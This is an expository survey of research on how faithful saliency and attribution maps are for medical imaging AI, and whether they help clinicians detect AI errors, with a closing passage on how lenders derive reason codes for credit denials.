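In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020), Arun, Gaw and colleagues repeated the weight test on two sets of chest X-rays, one for collapsed lung and one for pneumonia. They compared maps by structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images and 0 for images with no structure in common. A method passed if its maps before and after scrambling the weights were less similar than the maps of two randomly chosen patients.

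| Method | Photographs, clothing and digits (2018) | Collapsed lung (2020) | Pneumonia (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Guided Backpropagation | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Integrated Gradients | Mixed | Fail | Fail |

Grad-CAM has the best record here, but it failed when another group ran the test on X-rays of the upper limb, where gradients and Integrated Gradients passed. The pass mark may explain some of these reversals, because it depends on how similar different patients' maps are, which varies with the method and the part of the body.

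Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) made two deeper criticisms in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. First, a map of pure noise does well on the test because it changes completely every time. Second, features that respond strongly in the lower layers tend to keep affecting the output after random weights replace the layers above them, so even a correct map should still partly resemble the original. The test can therefore expose a method that ignores the network, but it is poor at ranking the other methods.

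### Comparing maps with radiologists' outlines

Localization is easier to score. Arun and colleagues treated each pixel of a map as a prediction of whether that spot was diseased. Precision is the share of marked pixels that lie inside the radiologist's outline, and recall is the share of the outlined area that the map marks. The area under the precision-recall curve is 1 for a perfect map.

They compared the eight methods with two alternatives. One was a network trained on outlines to locate the disease. The other was the average of all the outlines in the training and validation images, a single blurred patch that they used for every patient.

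| Source of the map | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst attribution method | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Best attribution method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Same average patch for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

For pneumonia, the fixed patch beat every attribution method except XRAI, although it contains no information about the patient or the network. A red area over the lower lung on an attribution map can therefore be in roughly the right place just because pneumonia often occurs there.

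XRAI, which builds its map by adding whole regions of the image in order of their attribution, located disease best but failed the weight test on both datasets because its maps changed too little after scrambling the network's weights. Its maps still overlapped the disease better when the network was trained than when it was random, so they depended partly on what the network had learned. For two smoothed gradient methods, pneumonia maps from a random network overlapped the disease better than those from a trained one.

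Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* describes a larger study, led by Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and Adriel Saporta and published in October 2022, that compared seven attribution methods with radiologists. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on a test set of 668 chest X-rays. Three other radiologists then marked the same findings to show how closely experts agree, and the team used that level of agreement as the standard for the maps.

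Grad-CAM generally did best, but its overlap with the reference outlines was on average 24% lower than the radiologists', and its brightest point fell inside the outline 29% less often. The gap was widest for lung lesions, where overlap was 76% lower. Grad-CAM did worst on small findings and complicated shapes, as one would expect from a grid of 14 by 14 cells. But on two findings, consolidation and atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung), it overlapped the reference outlines better than the radiologists did. Its maps were somewhat better when the network was more confident.

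Three-dimensional scans are harder because the map has to mark the right slice as well as the right spot. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM maps without knowing which method had produced them, and judged that 37 marked a slice containing the lesion and none pointed to its core. Only one person rated the maps, and the study was presenting a rival technique, but another radiologist would be unlikely to disagree much with a score of zero out of 150.

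None of these scores can distinguish a bad map from a bad network. The chest X-ray network detected support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, with an AUC of 0.969, yet Grad-CAM's brightest point fell on the device in only 36% of cases. The map may have been wrong, or the network may have learned to recognise the kind of patient who has a device and the map correctly highlighted other parts of the image.

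Arun and colleagues raise the same problem with collapsed lungs. Much of a chest tube may lie outside the outlined area, so a localization test would give a lower score to a map that correctly showed a network using the tube as a shortcut. The same would happen with pneumonia if the network relied on signs that the patient was already in hospital, such as the look of a portable X-ray.

### Changing the output without changing the map

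Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, tested whether a map changes when the network's prediction does. They altered 191,229 chest X-rays and 7,022 brain MRI images in ways too small to notice easily. To test sensitivity, they designed some alterations to change the prediction without changing the map. To test robustness, they designed others to change the map without changing the prediction.

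Their measure, which *Prediction–Saliency Correlation (PSC) for evaluating saliency methods in radiology AI* (2023) summarises, is the correlation between the two kinds of change:

$$\mathrm{PSC} = \mathrm{corr}\big(D[f(x), f(x')],\ D[S(x), S(x')]\big)$$

Here $x'$ is the altered image, $S$ is the map, and $D$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. A value of 1 would mean the map and the prediction always change in step. On the chest X-rays, the best of seven methods reached 0.25 for sensitivity and 0.12 for robustness.

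For atelectasis, the alterations could lower one network's AUC from 0.83 to about zero, so that it ranked nearly every healthy patient as more likely to have the condition than nearly every sick one. The Grad-CAM maps from before and after the alterations had a structural similarity of 0.82. In the robustness test, the AUC stayed at 0.83 while the Integrated Gradients maps moved to a region the researchers had chosen in advance.

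The researchers also tested a research prototype from a commercial vendor without access to its inner workings. Its AUC fell by 8.6%, but its maps did not change. Two radiologists who looked at 270 pairs of X-rays correctly identified the altered images less than 44.8% of the time, so a doctor would be unlikely to notice such alterations by eye.

A gradient map can fail the sensitivity test even when it shows the model's gradient correctly. In a linear model, for example, the gradient is the same for every image, so the map does not change when the output goes from "healthy" to "sick". The failure still matters, because a radiologist expects the map to explain this patient's result, and a map that is identical for opposite results cannot do that.

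The alterations were also deliberate, and ordinary scanner noise is unlikely to produce the same combinations of pixel changes. The study therefore shows that maps and predictions do not always change together, but it does not measure how often this happens in a hospital.

### Removing what the map marks

Deletion tests measure dependence more directly. Researchers remove patches from the image a few at a time, starting with those the map ranks highest, and plot how the network's confidence falls. The smaller the area under that curve, the better the map identifies what the output depends on. Insertion tests start with an empty image and restore the highest-ranked patches first, so a larger area is better.

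It is difficult to choose what to put in place of a removed patch. Poolpol and colleagues compared several options on a breast MRI network that sorted scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. One was to fill the patch with "black", a value far below any in the test images. Another, attention masking, leaves the patch out of the calculation. It works only for transformers, a type of network that divides an image into patches and combines information across them.

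| Order of removal | Area with black patches | Area with attention masking |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.417 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.412 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.336 |

With black patches, every map appeared about as uninformative as a random order, probably because the network had not been trained on such values and its predictions broke down whichever patch was blacked out. An area of 0.355 is close to one third, the average expected from a three-class network with no useful information. With attention masking, the same maps did clearly better than the random order, and Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout did much better than the others.

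This is some of the better evidence in favour of Grad-CAM, but the network was right only 57% of the time and the test set had 116 scans. The advantage also depended on asking about a particular diagnosis. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged the Grad-CAM maps over all three classes, the area rose to 0.475, not far below random. A product that shows one general map of "important" regions may therefore lose most of Grad-CAM's advantage.

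Convolutional networks, for which Selvaraju and colleagues designed Grad-CAM, have no equivalent of attention masking. One alternative is to retrain the network on images with the marked regions removed, so that the gaps are no longer unfamiliar. In a well-known test of this kind, several attribution methods did little better than random. However, the retrained network is not the one the maps were meant to explain, and later work found that filling the gaps with a fixed value can also distort the test. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* reports that a random mask outscored Grad-CAM on chest X-rays on another measure, and urges caution about that measure.

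### Better overlap without better faithfulness

Developers can train a network so that its maps look better. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) tested whether such maps also describe the network better. They trained networks to distinguish three types of brain tumour on 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients. One version had ordinary training, and the other had an extra objective that rewarded consistent Grad-CAM maps, so that flipping or cropping an image would flip or crop its map in the same way. They did not use the tumour outlines to train either version.

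| Measure | Ordinary training | With the extra objective |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| Brightest point inside the tumour | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of the map's total inside the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal of whole regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

A doctor would probably prefer the second set of maps, because they line up better with the tumour. But of the three measures of what the output depends on, one improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. The two changes were about as large as the variation between the five groups of patients the team tested the networks on, so they may be due to chance.

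With ordinary training, the brightest point of the map fell inside the tumour in only 7% of the pituitary tumour images, by far the worst localization of the three types. Yet these maps had the best scores for deletion (0.07) and for removing whole regions (0.91), and the worst score for insertion (0.43). The marked regions seem to have been necessary for the diagnosis but not sufficient for it. Alternatively, the network may stop diagnosing a pituitary tumour whenever any part of the image is removed. A comparison with random removal would have tested this.

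Earlier work on the same dataset showed that the type of tumour can be predicted from information outside the tumour, such as the surrounding anatomy and the choice of slice, so a faithful map might miss the tumour. If a network relies on that shortcut, training that concentrates the map on the tumour could hide the shortcut while the network goes on using it. Akter and colleagues did not show that this happened, and they used one dataset and one type of network. But a developer who reported only the first three rows of the table could not rule it out.

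### Whose stability?

People tend to trust a map more if it stays the same when developers retrain the network. Arun and colleagues trained the same type of network twice on the collapsed-lung images and compared the maps. Maps from XRAI had a structural similarity of 0.64, while those from SmoothGrad, a smoothed gradient method, had 0.18. For comparison, the outputs of two networks trained to outline the collapsed lung had a similarity of 0.98. No attribution method reached 0.5 when they compared maps from different types of network.

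The level of agreement doesn't show whether the maps are faithful. XRAI produced the most repeatable maps, but they changed too little when the researchers scrambled the network.

Elangovan and Ting argue that stability depends on the combination of network and attribution method. As the previous section described, they compared maps before and after the last phase of training, and changing the method reversed the stability ranking of two networks. They used only the 2,430 chest X-rays that all three of their networks classified correctly both before and after that phase, so corrected mistakes cannot explain the result. The third network, ResNet50V2, came last with both methods, but its overlap fell from 0.52 with LayerCAM to 0.38 with Grad-CAM++. For COVID-19 images, InceptionV3's overlap fell from 0.72 to 0.40.

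The two methods are similar. LayerCAM weights each cell of a feature map by its own gradient, while Grad-CAM++ gives each feature map a single weight. If such a small difference can reverse a ranking, a vendor's claim of "stable explanations" is meaningless unless the vendor names the method. However, the last phase of training changes the network, so some of the changes in the maps may accurately reflect changes in how the network makes predictions. The experiment cannot separate these from the changes that the attribution method introduced.

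### Finding shortcuts

The strongest argument for attribution maps is that they have helped researchers find real faults. Early in the pandemic, many groups trained networks to detect COVID-19 on X-rays, often taking images of infected patients from one source and images of uninfected patients from another. *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) examined such networks and found that they did very well on new images from the same sources but much worse on images from other hospitals.

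Attribution maps suggested why accuracy dropped at other hospitals. They often highlighted areas outside the lungs, including the edges of the image and the letters that technicians place on an X-ray to mark left and right. The researchers also trained a second kind of network to turn negative images into positive ones, and it altered some of the same features. The maps, the altered images and the drop in accuracy, which was measured without maps, were three separate kinds of evidence of shortcuts.

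Attribution maps do not have to be very reliable to be useful to developers. A developer who follows up a misleading map loses an afternoon, while one good lead can save a project. But a radiologist who uses a map to decide whether to believe a result for one patient needs that map to be right, and usually has no second test to run.

The letters were also easy to recognise as a fault, because they obviously have nothing to do with COVID-19. To test maps more generally, researchers plant their own shortcuts in images. Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, added three kinds of artificial confounder to chest X-rays and checked whether explanations revealed the networks' reliance on them. SHAP was the best of the five post-hoc methods and identified the faulty networks reliably. An interpretable model that produces its own maps did about as well.

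The researchers in that experiment knew what they had planted and could measure how much of the map fell on it. A developer with a real dataset does not know which spurious signals to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks that verifiably relied on planted signals and tested whether someone who did not know the signal could discover it from the explanations. The methods they tested were ineffective, especially when the signal was something like a blurred background rather than a visible object. Attribution methods also appeared to show reliance on signals that the network did not use.

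The two results are compatible. Maps can help to confirm a suspicion about a specific object in a specific place, but they are much weaker at suggesting what to suspect. Blur, exposure and the type of X-ray machine affect the whole image, so a map has no single place to highlight. Other shortcuts, such as chest drains, lie on top of the anatomy. A drain is far narrower than the 2.5-centimetre cells of a Grad-CAM grid on a chest film, so a highlighted patch over the drain will also cover the lung beside it, and a radiologist may well mistake it for a sensible map of a collapsed lung.

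Checking maps only on their own data can also falsely reassure developers. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* tested networks that detect glaucoma in photographs of the back of the eye. On the researchers' own images of glaucoma, most maps emphasised the upper and lower parts of the optic disc, as medical criteria would suggest. On images from other sources, the networks were less accurate and this agreement disappeared, even where accuracy fell only slightly. A hospital would have needed to test the network on its own patients to discover this, because the developer's maps would have given no warning.

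## Experiments on doctors who are shown AI explanations

An attribution map that correctly shows a network relying on a shortcut helps the patient only if the doctor notices the fault and overrules the network. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether clinicians do this in a randomised experiment, published in JAMA in 2023, and found that the maps made almost no difference. Most later experiments had similar results. Explanations tend to make people follow AI advice more often, which is useful when the advice is right, but they rarely help people notice when it is wrong.

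### A biased model with a revealing heat map

The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read written cases (vignettes) of patients with acute respiratory failure, whose cause is often hard to determine. Each case gave the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. Participants assessed pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease separately for each patient. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the university's account by Malcom and Smith, puts clinicians' accuracy without AI at about 73%.

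Each clinician saw nine vignettes, according to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors. The first two came without AI and served as a baseline, the next six included an AI model's predictions, and the last included advice from an imaginary colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a heat map with each prediction and 231 to see the prediction alone. Some predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over, and its heat map highlighted low bone density, which is irrelevant to pneumonia.

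| What clinicians saw | Change from baseline | Resulting accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 73% |
| Accurate model, no heat map | +2.9 points | 76% |
| Accurate model with heat map | +4.4 points | 77% |
| Biased model, no heat map | −11.3 points | 62% |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 points | 64% |

The biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by about eleven percentage points. Adding heat maps reduced that drop by about two points, an improvement that Healthcare Dive reports was not statistically significant. Most of the drop occurred because clinicians diagnosed diseases the patients did not have (lower specificity), as one would expect if they accepted the biased models' false alarms.

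The maps for the biased models marked only areas unrelated to the disease. They correctly showed the models' fault, and anyone who knew what to look for could see it, so poor maps can't explain this result. In principle, a map is most valuable in this situation. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected participants to notice the problem and disregard the predictions.

They may not have done so because nearly 67% of them were unaware that AI models could be systematically biased. A clinician who doesn't know this may take a strange highlight as a sign that the model has detected something too subtle for people to see. The researchers also suggested that clinicians might need training with explanations, or that text might work better than images.

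The participants were not specialists in reading X-rays, but specialists may do no better. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies and also describes a separate experiment in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Heat maps, with or without numerical attributes, did not reduce the radiologists' over-reliance on wrong AI suggestions. The researchers had designed these explanations by hand, so the result was not due to a faulty attribution method. In an eye-tracking study cited in the review, physicians paid no more attention to the explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

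Whether a system like the one in Michigan does more good than harm depends on how often it fails. If a share $p$ of its predictions resembled the biased ones, the average change in accuracy without heat maps would be

$$2.9(1 - p) - 11.3p$$

which turns negative once $p$ exceeds about 20%. With heat maps the same calculation gives about 33%. The gap between these thresholds is uncertain because it comes from small differences between the groups, but either way a few bad predictions can cancel the benefit of many good ones.

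### Following good advice and resisting bad advice

Doctors follow wrong AI advice even when it comes without an explanation. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately incorrect AI rating. With wrong advice, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. An explanation would improve safety if it made doctors less likely to follow wrong advice without also making them reject good advice.

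Researchers call this combination appropriate reliance. To measure it, they ask the doctor for an answer, show the AI's advice, and ask again. Two rates then matter:

$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{cases where the doctor switched to the right answer}}{\text{cases where the doctor was wrong and the AI right}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{cases where the doctor kept the right answer}}{\text{cases where the doctor was right and the AI wrong}}$$

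A doctor who always follows the AI scores 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second, and a doctor who ignores it gets the reverse.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports both rates for 46 physicians who answered medical questions with help from a language model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and each rate was a little over 64%. But the rates differed greatly depending on whether the model's answer included a supporting citation:

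| | No supporting citation | Supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted right advice after a wrong first answer | 34% | 77% |
| Resisted wrong advice after a right first answer | 92% | 35% |

A citation differs from an attribution, but both give the doctor a reason to believe the output. These physicians seem to have treated citations as a reason to agree, whether or not the answer was right. Some of the difference may come from the questions, since the model may have found citations more easily for some than for others.

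*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a more general experiment on AI advice, shows a milder version of this pattern. When the advice came with explanations in ordinary language, participants followed 74.6% of correct advice, up from 69.9% without explanations. They overrode 37.7% of wrong advice with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Overall appropriate reliance, which combines the two measures, still rose by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, although participants had become no better at telling right advice from wrong. A combined score can therefore make an explanation look safer than it is.

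The format of an explanation also affects how readily doctors agree with an AI's advice. In a 2024 experiment published in *Radiology*, Prinster and colleagues compared two formats among 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists. Local explanations were boxes around the areas of the X-ray that supposedly led to the advice, while global explanations showed a typical example of the suggested diagnosis beside the X-ray. Each physician read eight X-rays, and the advice was wrong for two of them, picked at random.

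| | Local (boxes) | Global (typical example) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Time spent on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

With either format, only about a quarter of diagnoses were correct when the advice was wrong. The difference of 2.5 points between the formats was not significant, but each physician saw only two cases with wrong advice, so the experiment had little power to detect a difference. Boxes made physicians quicker to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong, which the researchers call "reliance without verification". Physicians did not rate advice with boxes as more useful or feel more confident in their diagnoses, so they may not have noticed the format's influence.

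Physicians still diagnosed more cases correctly overall with boxes (76%) than with typical examples (71%), because three quarters of the advice was right. The experiment doesn't establish that either format is better than no explanation, because every physician saw some explanation. Radiologists drew the boxes and picked the examples to imitate a high-performing system, so boxes computed from a real network would probably be less accurate.

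*Fool Me Once?* (2024), which compared explanations in text and images, found that when the AI was wrong, correct explanations led users to agree with it. Suppose a program wrongly diagnoses pneumonia and points to a hazy area that is really fluid from heart failure. A doctor who checks will find the haze where the program marked it, and may then accept the diagnosis. The study also found that users did worse when the AI was right but its explanation contained many errors.

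### Where explanations have helped

Explanations can help doctors diagnose more accurately when the AI is right and they might otherwise miss something. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), Gaube and colleagues gave 223 physicians correct AI advice. Internal and emergency medicine physicians diagnosed X-rays more accurately when the advice came with marks on the image, though the effect was barely statistically significant (p = 0.042). Radiologists showed no clear benefit (p = 0.12), perhaps because they already knew where to look.

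*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* reports a test of software that recognises genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. One picture, of a person with Noonan syndrome, shows how an attribution map might help. The software diagnosed it correctly, and participants who also saw a map improved more and were more confident than those who saw only the diagnosis. A specialist on the research team said the map drew attention to the downward slant of the eyes, a classic sign of the syndrome. The researchers chose this picture because the two groups differed so much on it, so it isn't evidence of an average benefit. The map could also have helped in this way without being faithful, since it only had to direct the doctor to the eyes.

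To measure what an attribution map adds, researchers have to compare doctors' accuracy when they see the AI's prediction and the map with their accuracy when they see the prediction alone. Otherwise, they may credit the map with gains that came from the prediction. Ud Din and colleagues describe such a test with 35 neurosurgeons, who judged the grade of brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and an attribution map. The 0.8-point gain from adding the map was not statistically significant, and 31% of the changes that the maps prompted were wrong.

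*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports one of the most favourable recent results. Three radiologists read 912 images, first without and then with Grad-CAM maps. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they read about 25% faster. But they had already seen every image once, and a second look would probably have corrected some errors and saved time even without a map.

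In a vignette experiment, some physicians saw a language model's chain of thought, in which it set out detailed reasoning for its diagnosis. They were 12.2% more accurate than physicians without AI, 9.7% more accurate than those who saw a list of possible diagnoses, and 7.2% more accurate than those who saw the model's standard answer. These are overall figures, so they don't show how physicians fared when the reasoning led to a wrong diagnosis.

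In a breast cancer study, 28 clinicians made less accurate diagnoses when shown maps of the tumour's location and further details than when given simpler advice. Ud Din and colleagues rate this study as having a low risk of bias. Their review concludes that explanations based on examples or medical concepts look more promising than attributions. In one study it covers, showing 16 readers similar past cases raised their accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. But the strongest study of example-based explanations in the review, which favoured counterfactual images over attribution maps, measured understanding, trust and satisfaction among 118 people who were not medical experts.

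### What clinicians say about explanations

Surveys report more favourable results than experiments, at least for explanations in general. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, reviewed ten studies. Of the seven that involved medical images, four found a positive association between explanations and trust.

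That count depends heavily on opinions. In the largest of the four, 295 physicians in Taiwan were more inclined to trust and use AI if they found its results easier to explain or understand. This doesn't show that adding an explanation would change anyone's mind. In another, about 70% of pathology professionals agreed that attribution maps had increased their trust. By contrast, Gaube and colleagues' experiment with 223 physicians found little or no effect on trust. Rosenbacke and colleagues judged the risk of bias to be at least moderate in all ten studies.

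Opinions of attribution maps also vary with the design. In *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging* (Ihongbe, Fouad and colleagues, 2024), medical professionals viewed Grad-CAM and LIME explanations for pneumonia and COVID-19. They were positive about explanations in general and preferred Grad-CAM to LIME for coherence and trust, but had doubts about its usability in practice. In *Integrating Explainable Machine Learning in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Shulha, Hovdebo and colleagues, 2024), physicians who helped design a tool for COVID-19 liked a simplified overlay that showed only the patches making up 90% of the risk score, and liked being able to switch it off.

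The seven radiologists in *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025) were much less impressed. They complained that the maps were "very broad and generic" or marked the wrong areas. Five said they fully distrusted the model, and the other two leaned towards distrust.

In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026) asked 47 neurosurgeons to rate five kinds of explanation for software that outlines anatomy during pituitary surgery. Attribution maps had the lowest average satisfaction score, 3.62 out of 5, and maps of the AI's certainty had the highest, 4.18. The gap between attribution maps and the two next-lowest techniques was too small to be reliable. When the surgeons ranked the displays, they did not clearly prefer attribution maps to no explanation.

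Surgeons gave attribution maps only 3.53 for showing how accurate the AI's prediction is. Their doubts were reasonable on this point, because attribution maps don't show accuracy. Percentage scores for certainty got 4.38 on the same question, although the researchers had made up the numbers as an illustration. The high rating therefore shows that surgeons want this information, but not that software could supply it accurately.

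### Trust, reliance and accuracy can move apart

Stated trust is how much clinicians say they trust the AI in a questionnaire, appropriate reliance is how well they accept correct advice and reject wrong advice, and diagnostic accuracy is how often their final diagnosis is correct. An explanation can improve one of these while leaving the others unchanged or making them worse.

Clinicians don't always act on their stated views. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), a study of professionals who score sleep recordings, describes earlier evidence that clinicians may express scepticism about AI advice and still rely on it. Wagner and Schlippe report the reverse problem in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026). They surveyed 33 physicians and medical students, showing them eight kinds of explanation,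 each with one correct and one incorrect diagnosis.

| Display | Ease of understanding (1–5) | Speeds up diagnosis (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 2.73 | 2.06 |
| No explanation | 3.24 | 2.64 |
| Box | 3.67 | 3.36 |
| Box with written report | 4.18 | 3.82 |

The participants rated heat maps lower than no explanation on both questions, and heat maps also led to the most false diagnoses. With the participants' favourite format, a box and a written report, 32% of diagnoses were still false and another 20% were partly false.

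Accuracy can also hide over-reliance. Suppose an AI is right about 90 of 100 patients. A doctor who always follows it gets 90 right and misses all ten of its errors. A second doctor catches five of the errors but wrongly overrules the AI for ten other patients, so she gets 85 right and looks worse on accuracy alone. If the hospital then installs a new scanner and the AI is right about only 60 patients in 100, the first doctor gets 60 right. The second gets about 73 right if she overrules right and wrong advice at the same rates as before.

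Researchers have mostly studied outcomes that explanations tend to improve. In Ud Din and colleagues' review, 24 of the 33 studies that measured trust found that explanations increased it, and 23 of the 34 that measured diagnostic decisions found an improvement. Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations stopped clinicians from accepting wrong AI output, and two of these reported a benefit. Both used formats intended to make clinicians think harder, such as arguments for and against a diagnosis. In another of the six, ten clinicians accepted 86% of the AI's predictions, even for cases that the researchers had chosen because the AI was wrong.

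Interviews suggest some reasons why clinicians fail to catch AI errors even when they are shown explanations. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a study in which physicians and pharmacists who prescribed cancer drugs often skipped explanations that seemed redundant, complex or slow to read. Others misunderstood the explanations or looked for confirmation of what they already thought. The FDA's draft advice is for manufacturers to test explanations with their intended users. These tests will therefore detect over-reliance only if they include wrong AI outputs and record what the users decide.

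### What vignettes cannot show about practice

The Michigan participants answered a web survey, so their mistakes couldn't harm patients. In a hospital, a doctor can examine the patient again, order another test or ask a colleague, any of which might expose a wrong prediction. But hospital doctors also work under time pressure and with interruptions, which could make them check less. Vignette studies can't show which effect is stronger. Participants also tend to be young. In the *Radiology* experiment, the median age was 30, and three quarters of the physicians were still in residency.

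The Michigan researchers assigned heat maps at random, so the finding that the maps barely helped is well supported. The comparison with baseline is weaker because it was not randomised. The vignettes without AI always came first and involved different patients, so practice, tiredness or harder cases could have affected the figures.

The AI's advice is also wrong far more often in these experiments than a hospital would tolerate, in a quarter of cases in the *Radiology* experiment and half in Wagner and Schlippe's survey. Participants who notice this may become more suspicious than they would be at work, where a long run of correct results could make them complacent. But doctors who use one product for months may learn where it fails. No study in the review by Ud Din and colleagues followed clinicians for long enough to find out.

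The studies in that review were also small, with a median of ten clinicians, and only eight of the 51 had a low risk of bias. Four studies tested explanations in real or nearly real clinical work. One, on narrowed arteries in the neck, reported significantly better diagnoses at three centres, so explanations may help more in some hospital tasks than the vignettes suggest. None of the 51 studies measured whether patients did better.

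The heat maps in the Michigan study were also unusually easy to question, because the researchers designed them to mark only irrelevant areas. When a real network relies on a chest drain, its heat map may show a blurred patch that also covers the lung beside the drain. A busy doctor would be less likely to spot that fault than the participants were to notice a map that highlighted bone.

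## Tests of the reasons given for credit denials

The reasons a refused applicant receives depend heavily on how the lender calculates them. In tests on real credit data, reasons chosen with one form of SHAP were closely related to the refusals, while those chosen with LIME were sometimes little better than features picked at random. Even good tools often gave the same applicant different reasons. Accurate reasons also rarely showed applicants how to get approved.

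### From a score to a letter

To prepare an adverse action notice using a model, a lender scores the application, computes how much each feature contributed to the score, and groups features that describe the same thing. It then ranks the groups by how much they hurt the applicant, translates the top groups into standard phrases, and sends the applicant about four of these phrases.

Take an invented model with three features, where a delinquency is a missed payment and card utilization is the share of the card limit in use:

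$$\text{score} = 4 \times \text{income (in \$10,000s)} - 10 \times \text{delinquencies} - 0.5 \times \text{card utilization (\%)}$$

The lender approves anyone who scores at least 0. An applicant with an income of $40,000, one delinquency and 60% utilization scores 16 − 10 − 30 = −24. To rank the reasons for the denial, the lender has to compare this applicant with someone.

| | Applicant | Average, all applicants | Shortfall in points | Average, applicants who barely passed | Shortfall in points |
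|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income ($10,000s) | 4 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Delinquencies | 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.1 | 9 |
| Card utilization (%) | 60 | 50 | 5 | 35 | 12.5 |
| Score | −24 | −6 | 18 | 1.5 | 25.5 |

Income is the top factor in the first comparison and utilization in the second, much as the choice of average changed the letter for the earlier scorecard. The CFPB commentary on Regulation B permits both comparisons. It also lets a lender calculate the averages while developing the system, so they can be years old when the lender writes the letter. The average applicant in this example would also fail, with a score of −6, so a person could match the average on every factor and still be denied credit.

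Some lenders instead compare each applicant against a perfect record. McBurnett, Turner and colleagues, in *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability*, call this method "points below maximum" and describe it as an industry standard. The top-ranked reason for a denial can depend on where the lender caps income. With a cap of $100,000, one applicant loses 24 points on income, 10 on delinquencies and 30 on credit utilization, so utilization ranks first. With a cap of $150,000, the same applicant loses 44 points on income, which then ranks first.

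Grouping features can also change the order of the reasons. Suppose the model had two utilization features, one for bank cards and one for store cards, and each accounted for half of the 12.5 points in the second comparison. Delinquencies, at 9 points, would then come first unless the lender added the two utilization features together. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) treats card balance, limit and utilization as one block because utilization is the balance divided by the limit.

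The lender then translates the top groups into "reason codes", short phrases often taken from Regulation B's sample list. Blattner and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, ask how much information a lender loses when it compresses 100, 1,000 or 10,000 features into four of these phrases. Some reasons come from outside the model. If a lender automatically refuses anyone with a bankruptcy, it has to give the bankruptcy as the reason, but an attribution computed on the model would not show this.

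### The same applicant with two main reasons

The reversal in the table, which came from a three-feature formula, can also occur in a model built from many decision trees. Sudjianto and Burakov found one using simulated credit bureau records. Their applicant had a recent serious delinquency and 53% utilization. The applicant lost the most points on delinquency when compared with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed, but on card debt when compared with people who had passed despite payment histories closer to the applicant's, and whose utilization averaged 27%.

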